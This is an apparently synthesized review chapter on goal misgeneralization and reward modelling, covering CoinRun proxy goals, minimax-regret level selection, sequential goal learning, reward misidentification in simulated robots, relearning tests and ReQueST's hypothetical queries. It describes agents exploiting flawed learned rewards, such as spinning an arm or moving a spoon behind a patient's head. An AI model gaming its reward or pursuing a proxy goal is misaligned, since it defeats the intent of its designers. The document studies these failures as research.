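An agent trained on a game's true reward receives the same rewards as one trained with a perfect reward model. Experiments with such agents therefore give a rough upper limit on what reward modelling can achieve in a misspecified environment. If an agent learns a proxy for the intended goal even from the true reward, a more accurate reward model would not have prevented it.

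### Moving some of the coins

After seeing their CoinRun agents run past the coin, Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the same reward function but changed some of the levels. The coin stayed at the right-hand end in most levels and was placed at a random spot in the rest. With random coins in only 2% of the levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further.

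A character that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent would collect a coin that it couldn't see. Even the agents trained with every coin at the end of the level missed fewer coins than such an agent would, so the coin had some effect on them, although they usually ignored it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with a memory, and found even less sign that the agent responded to the coin. Their original agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

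Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of unusual levels. They trained ten agents for each range and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. When the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere, including the left and middle, where no training coins had appeared. So designers may not need to cover every position, as long as the coin predicts reward better than the end of the level does in the training levels.

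Slightly varying the goal's position during training does not always stop an agent from relying on it. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

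The 2% figure for CoinRun describes how often the policy met informative levels, not how many of them people would have to judge. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million steps of training contain at least 200,000 episodes, about 4,000 of them with a random coin, and the game scored every one automatically. Suppose people instead compared 5,500 pairs of clips, as in the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, and the clips came from the same mixture of levels. About 4% of the pairs, or 220, would include a clip from a level with a random coin, and many of those clips would be too short to show the character near it. But a reward model can apply what it learns from a few judgements to any number of episodes, so people might need to judge far fewer informative levels than the policy met.

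Another example from Shah and colleagues shows that a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the rewards contain enough information to identify the right one. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it but earn no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, learned to collect shields. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They had earned points for apples in training and never for shields, but overvaluing shields reduced their reward only slightly in the first 25 steps. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

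### Why a correct reward model may change nothing

On ordinary levels, a reward model that values only the coin gives the same rewards as the game. The learning algorithm uses nothing else from the reward model, so with the same initial network and random draws, every policy update and the final policy are the same as they would be with the game's reward. The reward model's score for a coin in mid-level never affects training.

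A reward model could differ from the game's own reward by giving partial credit for approaching the coin. This might speed up learning, but on ordinary levels an agent that approaches the coin also approaches the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an actor to choose moves and a critic to predict how much reward is still to come. PPO uses the critic's predictions to judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. The critic somewhat resembles a reward model, although it predicts future reward instead of scoring what has just happened. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from various stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned from correct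 rewards but associated them with the wrong feature.

The actor had learned yet another goal. Langosco and colleagues changed the level so that the character could walk through the wall at its end. The critic's prediction was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent acting on that prediction would have stopped there or come back, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. "Move right" therefore describes the actor's goal better than "move to the wall".

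Langosco and colleagues conclude that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. Their experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because the critic was also wrong and a PPO actor doesn't use its critic after training. But an ordinary policy doesn't use its reward model after training either, so an accurate reward model would not by itself redirect the policy.

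Giving the policy the correct reward as an input may not help. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that must visit coloured spheres in a particular order and can observe its own past rewards. In training, a partner bot often demonstrated the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers paired the agent with a bot that took a wrong order, it followed that bot too, despite repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy. The penalties gave the agent the information it needed to change course, but its training had not taught it to use them in this way.

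A correct reward model could make a difference in two fairly clear ways, through further training on levels with moved coins or through planning. A planning agent simulates several courses of action, uses the reward model to score the predicted outcomes and carries out the best one. With the weights (4, 0) from the two-weight model, stopping for a coin in mid-level would score 4 and running past it would score 0. Planning needs a good simulation of the game and a reward model that is accurate on simulated states. The CoinRun agents did not plan, because their networks went directly from the picture to a move. Both approaches require the reward model to score situations where the coin is not at the end of the level.

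### Searching for the levels that matter

If informative levels are rare, a training program could search for them and use them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies when this works. It defines two kinds of level using a true goal and a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true return. In the paper's formal setting, a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

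The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so the theorem assumes that it stops at some policy within ε of the optimum, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of the policies that training could stop at pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy, which loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If the coin is moved in one level per thousand and the tolerance is one per cent, such a policy counts as good enough. The theorem shows only that training could end at such a policy, and whether it does depends on inductive bias.

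The alternative is to minimise regret on the worst possible distribution of levels:

min over π of (max over Λ of G(π, Λ))

Here π is a policy, Λ is a distribution of levels and G is the policy's expected regret, measured by the true goal. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle be best on all of them, which makes the minimum zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on the worst distribution, and so on every other. This gives the second theorem, that any such policy is within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever α was. The guarantee covers only levels within the chosen space, and it assumes that training finds such a policy.

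In practice a second program, called the adversary, selects levels on which the agent's regret seems high. An agent that runs past coins has no regret on ordinary levels and a lot on levels with moved coins, so the adversary should select more levels with moved coins. Selecting levels where the agent merely scores badly doesn't work as well. When the researchers tried this in a maze, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, although only 18% of ordinary levels were unsolvable. Unsolvable levels produce no regret because no policy could do better on them.

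The main experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with additional tests at zero and 100%. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training began to produce agents that pursued the intended goal.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
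| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Regret-based methods usually needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels than ordinary training did. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked at 1% and some at lower shares. The most robust combination edited existing levels to make similar ones and used a program that solved each level to calculate regret exactly. It worked in all three environments at every share above zero. In Cheese on a Dish, longer ordinary training helped at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

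However, each method that had to estimate regret from the agent's own results failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough. In Keys and Chests, level editing with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The estimate compared the agent's current return with the best it had ever achieved on that level. Agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low on those levels, where regret was high. In the main experiments, edits also could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, level editing worked even if the original levels included no distinguishing ones. This still requires someone to treat the cheese's position as something that can vary and build an editor that can move it.

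For reward modelling, the most important assumption is that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this assumption and acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If a reward model for CoinRun had learned the proxy weights (0, 4), an agent that ran past a coin to the end would appear to have no regret. An agent that took a coin in mid-level would end the level early and appear to have lost 4 points. The adversary would seek out levels on which the agent still collected coins, and training would discourage the behaviour that the designers wanted. A search for high regret can find where a policy departs from the reward model, but it can't show that the reward model has the wrong goal.

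### Correcting a goal late

In all the CoinRun and grid-world experiments, the training mixture included the informative levels from the start. Designers may instead discover a proxy after training and add such levels then. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how earlier goals affect later ones. Its agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a blue diamond. Twelve agents trained on one object only. Another 96 trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first, for another 3 million. The researchers then put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair.

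To check whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and predicted choices from the differences between scores. Reward models use the same Bradley-Terry approach for people's choices. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object 89.73% of the time on average across about 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with an additional, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents had never had to choose between most of these objects during training, so the result supports the idea that a policy can have stable preferences that were untested in training.

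Agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, colours and shapes that appeared only in the first goal had much higher preference scores than in otherwise similar agents that had never trained on them. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about what was new.

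Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Suppose, for simplicity, that all features are equally easy to learn, and that training raises the goal's features equally until the goal is worth 1. An agent trained on a red diamond then values red at 0.5 and diamond at 0.5, so a red cross is already worth 0.5 to it. Training on red crosses adds the missing 0.5, split equally between red and cross, which brings red to 0.75 and cross to 0.25 and leaves diamond at 0.5. The agent now values the red cross at 1 and the red diamond at 1.25, so it would choose its old goal over its new one. Real agents don't follow these numbers, partly because crosses were much easier to learn than other features, but the example shows how an agent can fully learn a new goal and still keep an old one.

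This suggests that designers can't correct a proxy just by rewarding the intended goal for a while and checking that the agent reaches it. It doesn't show that late correction fails, because the second-stage mazes in the 96 two-stage runs contained only the new object, so the agent never had the chance to go to the old one and earn nothing. In a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, the agent can still go to the right-hand end, and it earns nothing for reaching it. In Brown and Young's model, if an unrewarded red diamond is present while the agent trains on red crosses, the value of diamonds falls, and it falls more the more often the agent goes to them. Late correction is therefore more likely to work when the old goal is still available but unrewarded.

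The word "early" also overstates how much the order of training mattered. The full model predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last training stage and 87.1% for one that used both stages but ignored their order. Most of the effect therefore came from having trained on a goal at all.

### What toy environments can establish

Results about which proxy an agent will learn don't carry over well from one toy environment to another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to it. Colour seemed to matter more than shape, but the reverse was usually true in Brown and Young's mazes.

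Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the first result with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and over 10 million test episodes. They attribute the preference for colour to agents detecting the goal through one colour channel of the image, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference. Brown and Young used only one seed for each agent, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than the individual cases.

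Simplicity alone doesn't determine which goal an agent learns either. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, conjectures that agents tend to adopt the simplest goal that works in training, because more settings of the network's parameters produce it. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching the cheese and reaching the dish are equally simple. The researchers normally gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With only one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when a small share of levels distinguished the two goals. Adding copies of the dish's position made training much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish. This fits the two-weight model, in which the feature that the network registers more strongly receives more of the credit.

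Researchers can use a toy environment to prove that a failure is possible with a correct reward, and can change one thing at a time to find out what causes or prevents it. In these experiments, the benefit of distinguishing situations is well supported, since it appeared with different games, networks and algorithms. The share of these situations that agents needed varied from 1% to 10%, even in similar grid worlds. The experiments do not measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use, and Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it. They propose measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they later change. They also consider it very hard to anticipate all the relevant variation before deployment. It was easy in CoinRun because the researchers already knew that the coin had always been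 in the same place.

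## Experiments in which the reward was learned from comparisons

When the reward is learned from comparisons, the reward model can learn a proxy before the policy does, whereas only the policy could learn one when the game supplied the reward. A policy that trains perfectly on the learned reward will then pursue the wrong goal. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with simulated robots and small grid worlds.

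### Accurate reward models and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a reward model that predicts held-out comparisons well but produces bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. The paper studies three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm must carry a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm must scratch a particular spot on a person's arm.

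A program, rather than people, judged the comparisons. For each task, it ran an expert policy and replaced some of the moves with random ones, at six noise levels ranging from no random moves to all random moves. It recorded 324 runs, paired each with every other, and marked the run with the higher true reward as the better one. This gave 52,326 comparisons per task, far more than anyone would collect from people for such a simple task. Tien and colleagues fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained an agent on it for a million steps. They trained another agent on the true reward.

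| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The reward models scored the failing agents higher than the successful ones, so poor training of the policy doesn't explain these failures. In Reacher, the reward model gave the failing agent 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, while their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6.

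The feeding robot's reward model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if the spoon is behind it. In simplified form, the correct reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d. With the spoon 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, both give −20, and at the mouth both give 0. But 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20. In most of the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two formulas agree. The agent that optimised the learned reward moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

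In Reacher, states with high reward happened to have slightly higher joint speeds in the recorded runs, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. At speeds far outside the range in the data, the bonus outweighed the rest of the learned reward. The held-out comparisons could not reveal this flaw because they came from the same kind of noisy expert runs as the training comparisons.

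More data helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with the full set. In Reacher, the full set raised the rate only from 0.040 to 0.100. More data also helped in Half Cheetah, where a simulated robot has to run forwards and the true reward depends almost entirely on its speed. There, the reward models trained on the two larger sets no longer scored the worse agent meaningfully higher.

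### Distractors, noise and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Distractor features are inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as the joint speeds in Reacher. The more of them the reward model received, the worse the Reacher agent performed, and removing them all greatly improved its performance. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the feature the model misused, the distance from spoon to mouth, does affect the reward. Listing the irrelevant features can therefore prevent some errors but not this one. In CoinRun, the end of the level would count as a distractor, but a designer can't just delete it from the image.

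Label noise also worsened the agent's performance. One simulated judge made mistakes with exactly the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and so mislabelled about 2.9% of the large set. A reward model trained on these labels was at least as accurate on the test set as one trained on perfect labels, but it produced a worse agent. Skalse and colleagues proved that such mistakes make comparisons more informative, but their theorem assumes unlimited judgements of each pair, whereas here each pair was judged once. In general, a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse agents than models with 0.985.

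A reward model also needs to observe whatever the preferences depend on. In Feeding, this includes how much food reaches the mouth and how much lands on the floor. When the reward model had this information, the agent's success rate was 0.973, and when it did not, the rate was 0.040. That robot brought the spoon neatly to the mouth after spilling the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 0.990 of the time without observing the food, so the policy could do without the information but the reward model couldn't. (The 0.973 is much higher than the 0.603 in the main experiment, so these figures are best compared only with each other.)

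Itch Scratching shows that a reward model may fail even with complete information. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the quantities needed to identify a scratch, but the researchers tried more data, a larger network, perfect labels and removing distractors, and none of these produced a robot that scratched. Performance rose sharply once they added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

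The agents scored well on the learned reward only by reaching situations outside the training data, so an obvious remedy is to penalise them for doing so. Tien and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish situations in the comparison data from those the agent had reached while optimising, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. They tried four strengths of penalty, and performance became even worse. The agent apparently learned to exploit the second network too, which was not updated while the agent trained. Tien and colleagues still think other versions of the penalty might work. No version would help on ordinary CoinRun levels, though, because an agent that runs to the right-hand end encounters only situations well within the training data.

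### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

In those experiments, the comparisons were complete before the agent started training. In the usual loop, the agent and the reward model develop together, and the agent often performs well by the end. This does not show that the reward model has learned the goal, because the agent's success may come from a series of temporary reward models, each good enough for one stage of training.

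McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested learned reward models by freezing them and training new agents on them from scratch. They call the agent trained while the reward model is being learned the sampler, and the new agent the relearner. In Half Cheetah, they collected 2,000 synthetic comparisons over 50 rounds and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, from one million to eight million steps in total. They ran the procedure ten times for each setting and trained five relearners on each reward model. Samplers performed better when they trained for longer, but relearners trained on the reward models from those runs performed worse.

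The likely reason is that the clips showed different ranges of skill. With eight million steps, the sampler became good early, so nearly all the clips showed it running well, whereas with one million steps they ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained mostly on good running gives poor guidance to a beginner, whose random movements were rare in the training clips. This remains a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear when they repeated the test in a 10 by 10 grid. If the effect holds more widely, using clips from a competent agent makes it harder to learn a reward that works for other agents.

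Averaging several reward models can help. In a grid with two rooms joined by a small doorway, the samplers stayed mostly in the rewarding room, and single reward models sometimes gave very high scores to squares in the other room. Some relearners headed for these squares and earned almost nothing. When trained on the average of five models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because the models rarely made the same error about the same square. In CoinRun, all five models could favour the right-hand end, and averaging them would not correct this.

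*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct flawed reward functions. New agents trained on the corrected functions performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used during the repair.

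Relearning is a stricter test of a reward model than accuracy, but it has to take place in the right environment. Suppose a reward model for CoinRun has learned to reward reaching the right-hand end of the level. A new agent trained on it with ordinary levels, where the coin is at that end, would learn to run there and would collect every coin, so the reward model would pass. It would fail only if the new agent trained on levels where the coin had moved.

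### Moving the goal

Some recent experiments do change the environment in this way. The closest to CoinRun are in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), which uses six grid tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the cue changes between training and test. In Lava-Position, the agent must cross a row of lava through a gap and reach a goal square. The goal is in its usual place in 90% of training levels but can be elsewhere in the test. In another task, the agent has to find the right door, which is usually in the upper wall during training. In the third, it has to fetch a key, and most training keys are yellow.

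The standard method, with 600 simulated comparisons, earned an average return of 3.5 in Lava-Position. Choosing the comparisons expected to be most informative hardly changed this (3.6). Chen and colleagues raised the return to 7.2 with a method that keeps a ranked list of runs. It picks a run whose rank is uncertain, uses a few comparisons to place it in the list, and infers others that don't count towards the 600: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. On the key task the improvement was small and could easily have been chance, and no method did well on the door task.

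Across the tasks, the most important factor was how often a run ended with a reward model that favoured the misleading cue. More data reduced this, but slowly. In a follow-up with the standard method, some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and the variation between runs fell to the level of the ranking method only with 1,500, five times as many as that method had used. These results fit the theory for training data in which distinguishing situations are present but uncommon. The goal was somewhere unusual in 10% of the levels, so a better choice of comparisons could include more of these cases, whereas CoinRun with every coin at the end has none.

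Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, used a simulated robot that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour in training, and the test swapped the colours. When the colours were not swapped, standard reward models predicted the comparisons with at least 98% accuracy from numerical descriptions of the scene and 83% to 100% from camera images. The table gives their accuracy after the swap.

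| Task | Numerical input, colours swapped | Camera images, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0.540 | 0.167 |
| Push | 0.987 | 0.610 |
| Place | 0.830 | 0.460 |
| Pull | 0.867 | 0.053 |

The model that learned the pulling task from images chose the wrong cube about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had almost certainly learned colour. The model that learned to judge pushing from numbers was nearly perfect, although its comparisons did no more to distinguish size from colour. A reward model can therefore learn the right goal even when the data don't determine it, and here the outcome depended heavily on the form of the input. CoinRun agents receive images, but we can't infer from this whether a reward model would learn the coin or the end of the level more easily.

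Hwang and colleagues addressed the problem without new situations by attaching a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". They used a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation, then trained the reward model to predict the preference from the part of the representation along that direction. A stricter version of the method also kept the remaining part equal for the two clips. With images and all four tasks, accuracy after the swap was between 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.53 to 0.87 for a standard model trained on the same four tasks together. Adding more comparisons without reasons brought little improvement.

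A reason can distinguish between two features that always occur together by naming one of them. In CoinRun, "because it got the coin" would do this, even for a clip from an ordinary level. But the reward model has to link the reason to the right feature of the image. The task descriptions already included the words "larger cube", and the standard reward models still confused size with colour. The four tasks used different colours for the larger cube, which helped the model link the shared reason to size. With only two tasks, accuracy on picking up from images was 0.707. A program supplied all the reasons, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

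A learned reward can still work in a new environment. In *Gran Turismo 7*, a racing game, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learned a reward from comparisons on one track and used it to train drivers on another with complex corners and changes in height. The best version produced lap times 0.4 seconds faster than the game's default reward. Presumably the features that the reward model had learned to associate with fast driving still indicated it on the second track. A reward model fails when the feature it has learned no longer matches the intended goal in the new environment. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) produced this failure in text with a model that should have learned to pick the odd one out but instead learned, for example, to pick whatever was not a fruit.

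### When another round of feedback helps

The usual reply is that people can keep providing comparisons after the first set. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this repeated process as a contest: the policy finds the biggest exploit in the current reward model, a person judges the result bad, and the next reward model incorporates that judgement. Errors in the reward then tend to become visible, because training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the reward model overrates.

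There is good evidence that feedback has to be interleaved with learning. Christiano and colleagues drew this conclusion after agents whose comparisons all dated from the start of training produced endless Pong rallies. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger comparison on nine games. The researchers froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained with continuing feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed.

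In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that the reward model gave points for states that usually lead to reward, including being on the top rung. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. Anyone watching would rate clips of either behaviour lower. With continuing feedback, they could do so as soon as the behaviour became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the feedback had stopped.

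Repeated feedback wasn't enough when Tien and colleagues tried it, even though the feeding robot seems an equally good candidate for correction. Once the robot moves the spoon behind the patient's head, a comparison with a run that stops at the mouth directly contradicts the signed-distance reward. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with all the original runs, and continued training both networks. Even with the smallest set of 40 original runs, this adds 445 comparisons per round. Test error stayed very low, but the agents still performed poorly. The cause is unclear. Each round adjusted existing networks instead of training new ones, which may have preserved old errors, and some true rewards were hard to learn in any case. Showing people the bad behaviour is therefore necessary for this kind of correction but doesn't guarantee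 it.

In CoinRun, the process would fail earlier. In the game as Cobbe and colleagues designed it, an agent whose goal is the right-hand end and an agent whose goal is the coin both run to the end, touch the coin and finish the level. The wrong reward doesn't lead the agent anywhere strange, such as the back of a patient's head, so a person who receives fresh clips sees a character competently collecting coins and correctly prefers the clips in which it succeeds.

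Suppose the reward model in the two-weight example starts with the proxy weights, 0 for the coin and 4 for the end. Clips from ordinary levels always change both weights by the same amount, so after any number of rounds the weights are (a, 4 + a) for some a, and the end is still worth 4 points more than the coin. In a large network, the gap between the two scores could grow or shrink for other reasons, but the person's new answers would not push it in the right direction.

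This conclusion is an inference from the rules of the game and how reward models learn. No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on ordinary CoinRun levels, collected further rounds of feedback and then moved the coin. A reward model might also favour the coin from the start, as the pushing model favoured size. Further rounds would then preserve the right goal but would not have produced it.

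Repeated feedback would still correct other mistakes in CoinRun. If the reward model overrated jumping, the character would hop on the spot and people would rate those clips lower. Feedback would also begin to correct the proxy if the loop continued after the coin had moved. People would see the first clips of the character running past a coin and could compare them with any in which it happened to collect one. But this correction depends on a change in the levels and comes after the agent has started to fail, which is acceptable in a video game but much less so for a robot that feeds patients.

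### What synthetic labels cannot show about people

Programs supplied almost all the labels in these experiments by comparing true rewards. The failures are therefore more convincing in one respect, because careless judging can't explain why a reward model failed after training on 52,326 correct labels. But the experiments reveal little about how people would judge the same clips.

When people rather than scripts label the comparisons, average performance is often similar. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score over seven datasets of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The gap was larger on some datasets, such as one walking task where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which used only synthetic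 labels in its main experiments, suggests that crowd-sourced labels may mix several sets of preferences, which may be hard for its algorithms to capture.

Human judges may also want something that the programmed reward doesn't measure. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, judges disagreed with the game's score on 5% to 10% of comparisons, sometimes deliberately. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Such preferences can also help. When Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, the robot learned better from their comparisons than from synthetic labels. In CoinRun, a judge might reward confident running, which would strengthen the proxy. Rewarding every movement towards the coin would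 have the same effect on ordinary levels.

Judgements also depend on how a clip looks and what people believe about the agent. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) displayed the true return above each clip, and in some comparisons most of its volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences change with what they have been led to think the agent can do. For example, someone who sees a two-second clip of a character running past a coin may assume that it will turn back if they think the agent is skilled. Instructions might help, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training people and rewording the question would bring their answers closer to the formula that the reward model assumes.

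A program that compares true rewards also provides no information beyond its comparisons. A person who has watched a hundred CoinRun clips may notice that the coin is always in the same place and wonder what the agent would do if it weren't, but the standard comparison interface gives them no way to report this.

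## Experiments in which people judged states the agent had not visited

If the agent never meets a coin in the middle of a level, a program could draw one there and ask a person about it. In a hypothetical query like this, the person judges behaviour that a program generated and the agent never carried out. In theory such decoupled feedback can be enough, but it still requires a way to generate the states to ask about. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses a model of the environment to generate them. Its method is called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

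The ReQueST paper explains the idea with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a runaway train continue or divert it onto another track. Suppose that in all the common situations, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other. A driver who minimises deaths and a driver who refuses to cause harm by intervening then do the same thing, so people's judgements of these situations fit both rules. The drivers act differently only when there are people on both tracks and more of them on the current one. Such situations are rare, so ReQueST constructs them instead of waiting for one to occur.

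### How ReQueST chooses its questions

ReQueST starts with recordings of behaviour in the training environment that include no rewards. In the original experiments, most of the behaviour was random. A generative model learns from the recordings which states an episode can start from and how each action changes the state. The model assigns any clip τ a probability p(τ), the probability of the opening state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the previous state and action.

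The program next searches for clips that would be useful to label. It measures usefulness with a score J(τ), and there are four versions of this score:

- Uncertainty is high when several reward models, trained from different random starting points, disagree about the clip.
- High predicted reward brings up behaviour that the reward model may be overrating.
- Low predicted reward provides examples of danger, which a competent agent would seldom reach.
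- Novelty is high when the clip is unlike those already labelled.

For each score, the program generates the clip that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The person labels every step of the clip as good, unsafe or neutral, and each label stands for a fixed reward. The program refits the reward models to all the labels and generates new clips for the person to label. This cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. The finished agent plans its actions with the generative model and the reward model.

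The number λ sets how much weight the program gives to realism. Suppose an ordinary clip has a J of 1 and a log p of −10, and a strange clip has a J of 3 and a log p of −30. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 0.5 and 1.5, so the program shows the strange clip. With λ at 0.2, they are −1 and −3, so it shows the ordinary one. At λ = 0, only usefulness counts, and the person may be unable to make sense of the result. At the opposite extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, every state after the first must be the one the model predicts.

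### Navigation, digits and a car race

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks. Programs with access to the right answers supplied all the labels.

| Test | Change between training and deployment | Basis of the generator | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Start moves to the opposite corner | Hand-coded coordinates | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 5 to 9 replaced by 0 to 4 | Images of all ten digits | Intermediate |
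| Car race | None | Recordings of random driving | ∞ |

In the navigation test, the agent is a point in a square, with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. In training it starts in the lower left corner, so it has little reason to go near the trap. In deployment it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with reward models trained on labels for real behaviour, which came either from an agent that pursued the current reward model or from random moves. These reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and agents that used them never succeeded in deployment and fell into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap.

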